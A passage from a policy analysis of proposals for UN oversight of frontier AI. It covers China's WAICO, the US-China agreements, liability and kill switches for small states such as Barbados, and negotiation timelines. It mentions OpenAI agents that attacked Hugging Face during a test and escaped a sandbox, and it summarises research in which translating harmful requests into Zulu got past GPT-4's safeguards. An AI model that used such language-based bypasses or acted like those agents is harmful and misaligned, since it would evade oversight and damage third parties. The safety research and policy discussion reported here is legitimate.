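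Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. That is a fair criticism of an accord without penalties, but the accord still weakens one American argument against Guterres. If external auditors can usefully examine a frontier model, complexity alone is not a reason to keep independent evaluators out.

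### China's action plan and its new organisation

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about development, including data, computing infrastructure, industrial uses and help for poorer countries. The point on safety is close to Guterres's proposal. In it, China calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and shared information about threats, within a safety framework that countries widely recognise. China also supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the plan, but does not propose an independent overseer, the part of Guterres's request that would require the biggest concession from a government with frontier developers.

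Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that same month. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Global Dialogue closed in Geneva. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Treaties like this one normally take effect only after enough signatories ratify them.

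Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation and commits it to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims are too broad to show whether WAICO will ever test a model. Its first practical benefit may be training, because Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years.

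Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. He has an obvious diplomatic interest in this, but the need is real, and the United States offered nothing similar in Geneva. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres may have wanted to keep China on his side, but WAICO is outside the UN system and could draw governments' time and money away from the framework he proposed four months later.

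Countries do not yet have to choose a side. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO, joined Pax Silica and signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, all within about three months.

### China at Bridgetown and in the Security Council

The UN expected Chinese experts at Bridgetown, but AFP quotes none of them. China's clearest statement came from its ambassador, Fu Cong, in the Security Council on 24 November. He urged countries to support the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In the same speech, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Fu said that he wanted a governance framework and standards with broad consensus, and that AI must always remain under human control.

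He argued that because all countries share the security risks of new technology, all should share its benefits. He also said that countries have a right to use technology for peaceful purposes, and that others should not stretch the idea of national security too far or build technological barriers. He did not name the United States, but China usually makes the same complaint about American limits on chip exports.

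So China would probably support a UN framework, but on conditions that could weaken it. Fu called for broad consensus, which could soften the framework's wording. He also objected to states using technological advantage to interfere in others' internal affairs, and China could apply the same principle to foreign inspectors who want to see a Chinese developer's records. He does not mention independent oversight in either Xinhua report.

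Testing looks more promising. In July a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative at a UN agency's AI summit in Geneva, asking organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. China could accept comparable tests without allowing foreigners to run them on its territory.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In May they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* However, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned their technology competition.

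The September summit in Washington produced the most useful result, a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Both governments announced it, which makes it firmer than an agreement that only one side describes. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a possible way to stop disputes from escalating.

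| Meeting in 2026 | What they agreed on AI | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To start talks between the two governments | Subjects and dates |
| 24 to 26 September, Washington | To set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications | Which incidents count and how quickly each side must report them |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and to work on joint safety measures | What the measures are and how either side would check them |

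The last row depends heavily on American accounts. Bessent described the military agreement on television, and Trump announced the joint safety measures, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two leaders did not discuss a definition of superintelligence. A promise to keep humans involved is also very hard to verify, and a commander who approves a machine's targets in two seconds is involved but has little control.

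Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new limits to strain relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies.

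AFP's judgement holds for binding international rules. The United States opposed even a scientific panel with no powers, and Trump's term runs until January 2029, well past Guterres's deadline. But Gill says the framework is not regulation, and the two governments have already accepted that they need to tell each other about AI incidents. Extending that to other countries would be difficult, but much easier than getting either government to admit a UN inspector.

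### What AI companies have asked the UN to do

Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments would have to cooperate internationally. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Amodei told the Council AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people manage it badly.

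Amodei proposed a ban on AI bioweapons, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he and Altman also called for international safety standards and shared testing. These requests match the first two parts of Guterres's framework, but they do not amount to a request for UN oversight.

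OpenAI went further in 2023, when Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. They wanted this to apply only to models above a high capability threshold, and argued that companies should be free to build weaker ones without that burden. OpenAI would have an interest in where a regulator set the threshold.

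Other companies want less. Zuckerberg, who thinks each company must make its own technology safe, called the White House accord "a start". At the same event, Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, companies already have enough reason to make their models safe, and a UN overseer would add little except delay. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests after a clear warning is evidence against this.

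A company gives up almost nothing by supporting cooperation at the UN while its own government blocks that cooperation. It would be better to judge OpenAI and Anthropic by whether they give evaluators from a foreign institute the same access as American ones before any law requires it.

### The case that a framework without them is empty

If the United States stays out and China joins only on soft terms, the members could still agree on a good definition of loss of control and set a capability threshold. But they might not learn that a model had crossed the threshold, and under these terms they could not have entered OpenAI's offices in June 2026 or ordered it to stop a test. Strict rules in member countries might also push developers there to move, so the framework would apply most firmly to the developers who posed the least danger.

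This argument is strong for oversight inside laboratories but weaker for the rest, partly because the industry is less concentrated than computing power is. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain signed the Paris Call. The Netherlands signed both autumn declarations and is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Neither country is likely to use its position against Washington, but both have more influence than their share of supercomputers implies.

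**Market access.** Member countries could require safety checks from any company that sells in their markets, much as Macron proposed. European privacy law is an encouraging precedent, because when it took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide.

Aviation emissions are a less encouraging example. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for emissions on all flights to and from Europe, including the part outside European airspace. China barred its airlines from complying without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that could shield American airlines. The EU suspended the charge for flights beyond Europe within the year. ICAO adopted a weaker worldwide scheme in 2016.

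An AI rule could have the same outcome, especially since Trump has already threatened tariffs over European digital laws. Companies will follow a foreign rule if compliance is cheap and their government doesn't object, but the US government strongly objects to rules on frontier AI. Still, without the European charge, countries might have waited much longer for any worldwide scheme.

Governments can also set conditions for what they buy, which is harder for another country to portray as an attack on its companies. The World Health Organization began checking medicines for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis in 2001. Large donors such as the Global Fund then mostly limited their funding to medicines that the WHO or a strict national regulator had approved. Manufacturers in India and elsewhere improved their factories to qualify, although no treaty required it.

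This worked because the donors bought on a huge scale and could choose between manufacturers. Health ministries buying AI have less money and fewer alternatives. A requirement for independent test results would help if many governments adopted it together, but it would not apply to models that developers never sell.

Countries that are willing to share warnings about incidents can do so even if the developer's government does not take part, because victims see attacks too. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Similarly, in April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactive contamination before the Soviet Union had disclosed the Chernobyl accident. Sweden's measurements helped force the Soviet Union to acknowledge the accident the same day.

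They could not recover the two days that had already passed, and a group of willing countries would have the same problem with AI. Its members could warn each other about an attack in progress, but not about agents that had misbehaved inside a Californian company weeks earlier. After Chernobyl, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and both superpowers signed it. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on suggests that the American and Chinese governments see some value in warnings even while they compete.

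A framework can start without a great power and admit it later. China and France refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but joined in 1992. A delay that long is far too long for AI, where a threshold can go out of date in months.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, worked faster. China and India initially stayed out. The treaty restricted trade with non-members, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. However, the United States, then home to the largest manufacturer of the chemicals, had supported the treaty from the start.

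An AI framework could copy the fund and perhaps the trade restrictions, and both might appeal to China if they gave its companies easier access to foreign markets. They would appeal less to the United States, which does not need the money and already sells its models almost everywhere. A future administration might join anyway if Congress had turned the White House accord into law, because American companies would then pay for audits that their foreign competitors could skip.

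## What countries that do not build frontier models would need from it

Barbados, like most UN members, buys AI built in other countries. It has no frontier developer to license, inspect or fine. At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" for the laboratory's models. allAfrica reports that she wanted to be able to tell the seller "that's it. No more" as a condition of the sale.

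| What it takes | The laboratory pays | The government can cut off the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A clause accepting liability, with a cap high enough to matter | A right to suspend the service immediately and without penalty |
| Law | A rule on who is liable, a court that can hear the case and a way to collect abroad | Emergency powers that also cover private companies |
| Engineering | Records that show whose agent it was and what it did | One point of control, a list of systems that use the model, and a fallback |

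### Making a laboratory pay

A contract helps only a bank that has bought something from the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Barbadian bank with no part in such a test could be attacked too. Even a customer might recover very little, because software suppliers usually cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Under that cap, a bank that pays $50,000 a year and loses $5 million would recover at most 1% of its loss.

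A bank without a contract with the laboratory would have to sue. Under Barbadian common law, it would normally need to prove that the laboratory had been careless and that this had caused the loss, using evidence held mostly in California. The Barbadian parliament could remove the first requirement by making developers liable without proof of fault. If the laboratory had no assets on the island, the bank would still have to ask an American court to recognise the judgment. California's courts can recognise ordinary awards of money but not fines, so a right to compensation would be more useful to Barbados than a large fine.

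The international convention on oil spills is a useful precedent. It makes a tanker's owner pay for pollution regardless of fault, up to a limit, requires owners of large tankers to carry insurance, and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. This works partly because a port can turn away an uninsured ship. Barbados could demand insurance from any AI laboratory that sells there, but an AI agent from a company that does no business in the country can still reach a Barbadian bank.

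The bank would also have to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know that at first. A laboratory that expected to pay large damages might be slower to come forward. Small countries therefore need the framework's incident reporting at least as much as liability rules. A non-binding framework cannot create a right to compensation, but states could use it to agree that developers must keep records of what their agents do and that foreign victims can sue in the developer's home courts.

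### Cutting off a model

A government can build most of an off switch for its own offices. If every request to a foreign model goes through one gateway that civil servants control, they can close it in minutes without the supplier's consent. The contract then only has to ensure that the government stops paying and keeps its data.

Private users are harder for a government to reach. A bank's customer-service tool may run on a frontier model bought through a software company in a third country, and the bank may not know which model it is. The government would need the legal power to order the bank to stop using the model, and a register of which organisations use which models. Joseph (2026), in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*, reports that Barbadian regulators found no measurable evidence of a systemic risk from AI to the financial system, but want closer monitoring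 of how firms use it. That monitoring could produce such a register. Hospitals and banks would also have to practise working without the model, or officials will hesitate to order them to stop using it.

A switch of this kind protects Barbados from a product it has bought, but not from agents that attack from a developer's own computers, as happened to Hugging Face. Only the developer, or a government with authority over it, can stop those agents. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Nation News' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported that American lawmakers wanted their government to be able to order dangerous AI tools turned off quickly. Even if the United States gained that power, Barbados would still depend on an American official to use it.

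A small buyer is more likely to get the suspension clause Mottley demanded than open-ended liability for hacked banks. The clause costs the seller a few days' revenue in a rare emergency. The liability could cost more than the whole Barbadian market is worth, so a developer would probably refuse the deal.

Buying AI systems together would help these countries with both. Small islands in the eastern Caribbean have bought medicines jointly since 1986 and brought their prices down, although they could choose between many manufacturers, while only a few companies build frontier models. The framework could include standard contract clauses for any ministry to use when it buys AI, like those the EU already offers its public buyers.

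A government can also avoid the negotiation by running a downloadable model on its own machines. It can then shut the model off itself, but it has to maintain the safeguards and may have no supplier to seek compensation from if something goes wrong.

### Who can test a model or respond to an attack

All of this takes specialist staff, and poorer countries have very few. Before the summit, Gill cited figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues. These teams take reports of cyberattacks, help victims contain them and warn others. The World Bank classes nearly 90 economies as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so on average there are more than five teams per high-income country and about one for every four low-income countries. If another developer's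 agents escaped, most low-income countries would have no such team to receive the warning.

Barbados does not fit this comparison well, because the World Bank counts it as high-income. But with fewer than 300,000 people, it cannot easily keep a team of AI evaluators busy or match what a developer would pay them. If donors used income to decide who gets help, they could exclude Barbados and several other small islands.

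According to Onmanorama (2026), the Scientific Panel found in July that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, cites OECD figures showing that 83% of the organization's mostly rich members have a body responsible for governing the public sector's use of AI, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

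### The Panel's brief on capacity

The Scientific Panel's second thematic brief, published on 22 November 2026, the day before the summit, concluded that countries do not need to build frontier models to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building their own. A country can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The data is the most reusable part but currently attracts the least investment.

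According to UNIN, smaller AI systems built for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. But many people cannot yet use AI. Boechat reports that about two billion people, 24% of the world's population, were still offline in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, 28.8% of working-age people in the richer North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the South.

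The Panel also suggested that countries taking these cheaper routes can avoid many AI risks. That is true of risks from the product itself, since a tool that identifies crop diseases is unlikely to break into computer systems. It is less convincing for attacks from abroad, because a country that uses only crop tools still has banks connected to the internet. According to the United Nations, the Panel had already warned in its September brief that a local failure of AI agents could spread across national boundaries.

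### Passing in English and failing in Zulu

The Panel found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that their safety protections are easier to bypass in some of those languages. A government that relies on tests conducted in English could miss both problems.

The second problem comes from how developers train models. A model first learns from a huge body of text, including some in small languages. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests, using examples mostly in English and a few other widely used languages. As a result, the model may understand Zulu well enough to answer a harmful question, but may not reliably refuse to. Separate filters that screen requests can have the same gap.

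Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University demonstrated this with GPT-4 in 2023. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, translated the replies back and judged whether the model had helped. It helped with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and about 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have got help with 79% of them. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, so these numbers do not describe current models, but the Panel's brief indicates that the weakness persists.

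In 2025, Singapore led a broader exercise by members of the international network of AI safety institutes, including Kenya's. They tested two downloadable models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI grader judged the answers. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and the AI grader was also more reliable in some languages than in others. A ministry that translates an English test and uses a model to grade the answers could therefore miss safety failures because of grading errors.

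Translating everything into English first does not fully close the performance gap, according to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*. Users of small languages also pay more, because companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and models tend to split these languages into more tokens than English for the same content.

This could affect Barbados too. Its official language is English, but many Barbadians speak Bajan, an English-based creole, and allAfrica reports that AI models can also be less safe in Caribbean creoles.

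### Local testing, shared chips and the fund

The Panel recommends test sets that native speakers help write. For Barbados, these might check whether a health chatbot understands a patient who describes chest pain in Bajan, and whether it gives an ambulance number that works on the island. A few nurses and a linguist could write several hundred such questions in a few weeks.

If a model passes all of *n* independent test questions, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 questions without a failure, the ministry could be fairly sure that the model fails less than 1% of the time on questions like these. If patients ask 100,000 questions a year, that still allows for up to 1,000 bad answers. Local testing can catch common failures cheaply, but it cannot rule out rare and serious ones, such as an agent that leaves its sandbox. Barbados would have to rely on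 larger institutes to test for those, so it also needs the framework's common testing.

Participants in Bridgetown also wanted neighbouring countries to share pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Governments, companies and charities would set the pools up together, so that every country had at least some computing power. Xinhua reported no size or budget for them. If the 15 member states of the Caribbean Community shared 1,000 chips, the pool could supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year, or about 584,000 for each country. Testing a downloadable model on eight chips for a week takes 1,344 chip-hours. Training a frontier model on 10,000 chips for 90 days takes 21.6 million, which would occupy the entire pool for about two and a half years.

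Such a pool would be more than enough for testing and adapting models, but not for competing with OpenAI. It would not help much with testing closed models, which run on the developer's computers. Barbados would need permission and deep access from the developer to test those, however many chips it had. Renting computing power might also suit a small island better than owning chips, which need expensive electricity, protection from hurricanes and replacement every few years.

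The idea for the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building predates Guterres's framework. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report by his UN advisory body, proposed a "global fund for AI". In the Global Digital Compact, UN member states then asked him for voluntary ways to finance capacity-building, so the money would come from donors rather than compulsory UN dues. The fund was still a proposal at the time of the summit.

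If the fund reached its $3 billion target and the 134 developing countries in the Group of 77 shared the money equally, each would get about $22 million. That would buy roughly 700 advanced chips at $30,000 each, with nothing left for electricity or a building, or it would employ 20 specialists at $100,000 a year for 11 years. The specialists would probably do more for safety, because they could test models, respond to incidents and negotiate contracts.

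Small countries could also share specialists. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* describes a UN-backed capacity-building network to which 14 countries, including Kenya, Brazil, China and Trinidad and Tobago, had nominated institutions. Barbados was not one of the 14, but an evaluation team in Trinidad could test models for the whole English-speaking Caribbean.

### Whether inclusion strengthens safety

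谭 reports that Mottley considers safety and inclusion inseparable because a state that can neither understand nor regulate AI cannot protect its people. The language research gives rich countries a self-interested reason to agree with her. Yong and colleagues used Zulu to get past GPT-4's safeguards without needing to speak it, and an attacker in London or Texas could do the same. When testers in Durban find such a gap and the developer closes it, the fix protects people in every country.

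The opposite worry is that a broader agenda pushes severe risks aside. *The UK Must Lead on AI Safety at Global Summits* (2026), a campaign petition, notes that the names of successive AI summits changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It also quotes the MIT physicist Max Tegmark on the 2025 Paris summit: "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". The change is real, but the petition attributes it to commercial interests, which are different from poorer countries' requests for test sets and trained staff. Inclusion could still dilute the framework because diplomats have limited time. A meeting that has to settle computing pools, languages and training budgets may never reach the question of who can stop a dangerous test.

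Some participants think the bigger danger for poorer countries is getting AI too slowly. Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted it to spread faster, especially in the global South. Microsoft has a commercial interest in selling AI, but a clinic without a doctor may well be better off with an imperfect diagnostic tool than with none. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the Scientific Panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Gill answered in a United Nations statement that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist" and that elsewhere it can displace workers and widen inequality.

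The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are often talking about different things, the speed of developing models and the speed of adopting them. Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI models cannot evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety. A developer could delay its next frontier model by a year without stopping a Barbadian clinic from adopting an existing one. The clinic's decision depends on whether anyone has tested the model with its patients, and whether staff can switch it off and keep working.

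## Whether states could agree on it by late 2027

States must finish a text before a country like Barbados can get comparable tests, model contract clauses and most of the other help it needs. Guterres gave them until about 23 November 2027. Earlier negotiations suggest that they could agree on a short non-binding instrument by then if they start early that year. A treaty would almost certainly take longer.

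### How long the Panel and the Dialogue took

Guterres first proposed a Global Digital Compact in September 2021, but ambassadors from Sweden and Zambia did not publish a first draft until 1 April 2024. States then negotiated and adopted the final version in less than six months. The compact only committed them to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so they had to negotiate again over what each would do.

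| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | States adopt the Global Digital Compact | |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly sets the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue | 338 |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members | 170 |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel publishes its preliminary report | 139 |
| 6 July 2026 | The Dialogue opens in Geneva | 5 |

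The whole process took 652 days, or more than 21 months. States spent 338 of those days, more than half, agreeing the terms of a panel without powers and an annual two-day meeting. If they needed as long again to get from a mandate to an agreed framework, the Assembly would have to order the talks by 20 December 2026 to meet Guterres's deadline.

They could go faster, since about half of the 338 days passed before anyone circulated a first draft in March 2025. The Assembly also took less than four months to negotiate an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which it adopted without a vote in March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors. But that resolution created no institution and gave nobody the right to check on developers. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is longer and more detailed, took two years, from November 2019 to November 2021. The United States had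 left UNESCO by then and took no part in the decision.

A non-binding text can therefore take from four months to two years, depending mostly on how much governments would be expected to do. Definitions and a common format for incident reports should take closer to four months. Independent oversight would take longer, even in a text without legal force, because governments would expect pressure to comply.

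### Two treaties on related subjects

The Council of Europe began negotiating its AI convention in April 2022. Ministers adopted it in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September, 29 months after negotiations began. An earlier committee had spent two years studying what a treaty might contain.

These were fairly easy conditions, because all 46 member states already shared a human rights treaty and a court. Even so, the United States, one of 11 non-members in the negotiations, did not want the convention to bind private companies in the same way as public authorities. Under the compromise, each state chooses how to deal with private companies, and national security is exempt. That is a discouraging precedent for Guterres, whose framework is mainly about private companies.

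The UN convention on cybercrime took much longer. Russia proposed the talks, and in December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open them. The United States and the EU's members voted against. The pandemic delayed the first full negotiating session until February 2022, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, five years after the original vote. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

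This history is a little more encouraging about whether opposition can be overcome. The United States and European countries joined the negotiations they had voted against, partly to get human rights safeguards into the text, and nobody asked for a vote on the final version. A majority could likewise open talks on AI over American objections, and the United States might then join to influence the result.

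If states began negotiating an AI treaty in January 2027 and took 25 months from first meeting to adoption, as the Council of Europe did, they would finish in February 2029. At the pace of the cybercrime convention, they would finish at the end of 2031. Trump would have left office by either date, but AI models would also have changed so much that any technical limits in the first draft would be useless.

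### The calendar for 2027

| Date | Event | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A new Secretary-General or a caretaker takes over | Staff and political support, or a delay |
| 3 and 4 May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | A public hearing on a draft or an outline |
| 14 September | The General Assembly's 82nd session opens | A review of the Global Digital Compact |
| From 21 September | High-level week | A chance for leaders to settle the last disputes |
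| 23 November | One year since Bridgetown | Guterres's deadline |

In November the Center on International Cooperation said the co-chairs of the May session were still working on a roadmap for the months ahead, so governments can still ask for the framework to be put on the agenda.

States would have less time to negotiate between the Dialogue and the deadline than it seems. Many diplomats leave New York in August, and the Assembly gets a new president in September, who may want to choose different people to lead the talks. After the 82nd session opens, only ten weeks remain, and delegations spend much of that time on the Assembly's other resolutions.

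### Who will succeed Guterres

The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gives leaked results from 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica who runs the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 votes in favour and four against. Two of the votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could veto her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana each had eight votes in favour.

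After the ninth poll, on 20 November, all eight candidates faced possible vetoes, according to *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (Arete News, 2026). The UN Charter has no rule for a Council that cannot agree on anyone (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). In 1950 the Assembly got around a Soviet veto by extending the term of the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, for three years.

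Guterres had almost three months to prepare in 2016, because the Council settled on him in early October. His successor will have a month at most, and will probably spend much of it on wars and the UN's finances. New Secretaries-General also choose their own senior officials, so Gill, who has done more than anyone else to explain the framework, could leave.

Six candidates discussed AI at a UN event on 23 July, four months before Guterres made his proposal. Two of them, Michelle Bachelet and Macky Sall, were no longer on the ballot by November. Rodrigues-Birkett came closest to Guterres's idea. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *UN Town Hall*, she wanted all 193 member states to write an AI governance framework that protects innovation while addressing young people's fears for their jobs and creativity. Those concerns are different from the risk of agents escaping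 a sandbox.

Grynspan stressed that companies, scientists and civil society groups should work alongside governments, and called the scientific work that Guterres had convened an important step. María Fernanda Espinosa, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, thought the UN was well placed to help countries share the opportunities and the risks.

Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, was the most sceptical. Many people want to copy his agency for AI. He came second in the 5 November poll, according to Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026). At the July event he argued against a "top-down" approach, because companies develop frontier models in many jurisdictions. He preferred a platform where governments and developers agree on some rules of behaviour. Asked about autonomous weapons, he said that nuclear-style verification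 "would be an illusion", since his inspectors track physical material.

His argument is weaker for frontier models than for weapons software, because inspectors could at least count the chips used to train the models. But a Secretary-General with his experience would have a lot of influence if he told states that inspections would not work. Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* quotes him calling AI "in and by itself neutral" and suggests that he is more interested in using it well than in governing it. The article's author runs a company that sells AI tools to diplomats, and wants the UN to use more such tools.

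Nusseibeh entered the race too late for the July event. In her vision statement, summarised in Al Bayan's *8 محاور في رؤية لانا نسيبة لمستقبل الأمم المتحدة* (2026), she writes that member states make the decisions. A Secretary-General, she writes, cannot impose consensus and can only offer evidence and options and bring the parties together. A successor with that view would probably help states that wanted a framework but not push reluctant ones as publicly as Guterres has.

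### A General Assembly resolution

This is the only one of the likely routes on which every state has a seat from the start. It would normally have five steps:

1. One or more governments circulate a draft resolution that sets the subject, the forum and a deadline. The Assembly adopts it, by a vote if necessary.
2. The Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, usually one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
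3. The co-facilitators collect views, publish a first draft, known as a zero draft, and revise it after each round of talks.
4. They put the text under a "silence procedure". If no delegation objects within a few days, they treat it as agreed.
5. The Assembly formally adopts the text. Any state can still ask for a recorded vote.

The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 resolution each took five to six months from first draft to adoption. At that pace, the co-facilitators would have to publish a first draft of the framework by June 2027. A tight but plausible schedule would have states order the talks by March, discuss an outline at the Dialogue in May, and negotiate from June to November.

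No state has a veto in the Assembly, and only votes for and against count. When the Assembly voted on the Panel's members in February 2026, 117 of the 119 states whose votes counted were in favor, and 60 would have been enough. If the Assembly treated the framework as a matter of peace and security, the framework would need a two-thirds majority, or 80 votes out of 119.

Delegations can weaken the text more at the silence stage, when a single objection can often get a sentence diluted or removed. The United States would probably object to an international overseer. China could object to outsiders seeing its developers' records, and some developing countries might hold out for money. By November the text could lose most of what Guterres meant by independent oversight without anyone voting against it.

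The majority can refuse to go along with this. Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future on the day in September 2024 when leaders adopted it. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and won by 143 votes to 7. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. But most of the Pact could be carried out without Russia's agreement. Outvoting the United States on frontier models would produce a framework rejected by the government with authority over most of the developers.

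### A text that a coalition opens for signature

A few governments could instead write the framework themselves, set a date and invite others to sign. Canada did this with landmines. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them back to sign a ban in December 1997. That gave them 14 months, slightly longer than Guterres has allowed, and 122 states signed a binding treaty on time.

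They managed it because governments that rejected a complete ban could not delay the text. The United States asked for exceptions during the final negotiations, failed to get them and did not sign. China and Russia did not sign either. The ban still did a lot of good, since many of the countries that signed had mines in the ground or in stockpiles. A treaty on frontier models without the United States and China would cover far less of the problem.

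The 32 states behind the Norwegian-Finnish call would be the obvious group to try this. Nobody outside the group could block them, although they could disagree among themselves about how much to require. They could have a text ready for leaders to sign during the high-level week in September 2027, then ask the Assembly to welcome it so that other governments could show support.

### The G20 under Britain

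Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a global agreement on AI. Officials known as sherpas would negotiate the wording over several months, ministers would settle what they could, and leaders would adopt the result at their summit. The United States, China, India and Russia are all members, as are the EU and the African Union, so most of the governments that matter for frontier models would take part.

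In May 2019, during Trump's first term, the OECD adopted principles on AI. Within three weeks G20 ministers, including those from the United States and China, had endorsed a set based on them. The principles were general and voluntary, and no government had to accept outside oversight, but the episode shows how fast the G20 can adopt wording that experts have already prepared. Britain could try the same with common testing, using the work of the safety institutes.

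The G20 customarily decides by consensus, so any member can usually block a text. But in November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and objected to a declaration without its agreement, and the other leaders issued one anyway. Britain would be reluctant to proceed without the United States on AI, because American participation is the main reason for choosing the G20.

The G20 also represents only about half of the UN's members, even counting every country in the EU and the African Union, and it leaves out Barbados. Britain could bring a G20 text to the Assembly for everyone to discuss, but by then the large economies would be reluctant to reopen it.

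### Since the summit

Guterres repeated his request in the Security Council the day after the summit but left out the deadline. Xinhua's report on the close of the summit names no government that offered to sponsor a resolution and gives no budget for the talks. A draft resolution with sponsors from several regions would be the clearest sign that states had taken up the proposal, followed by the appointment of co-facilitators.

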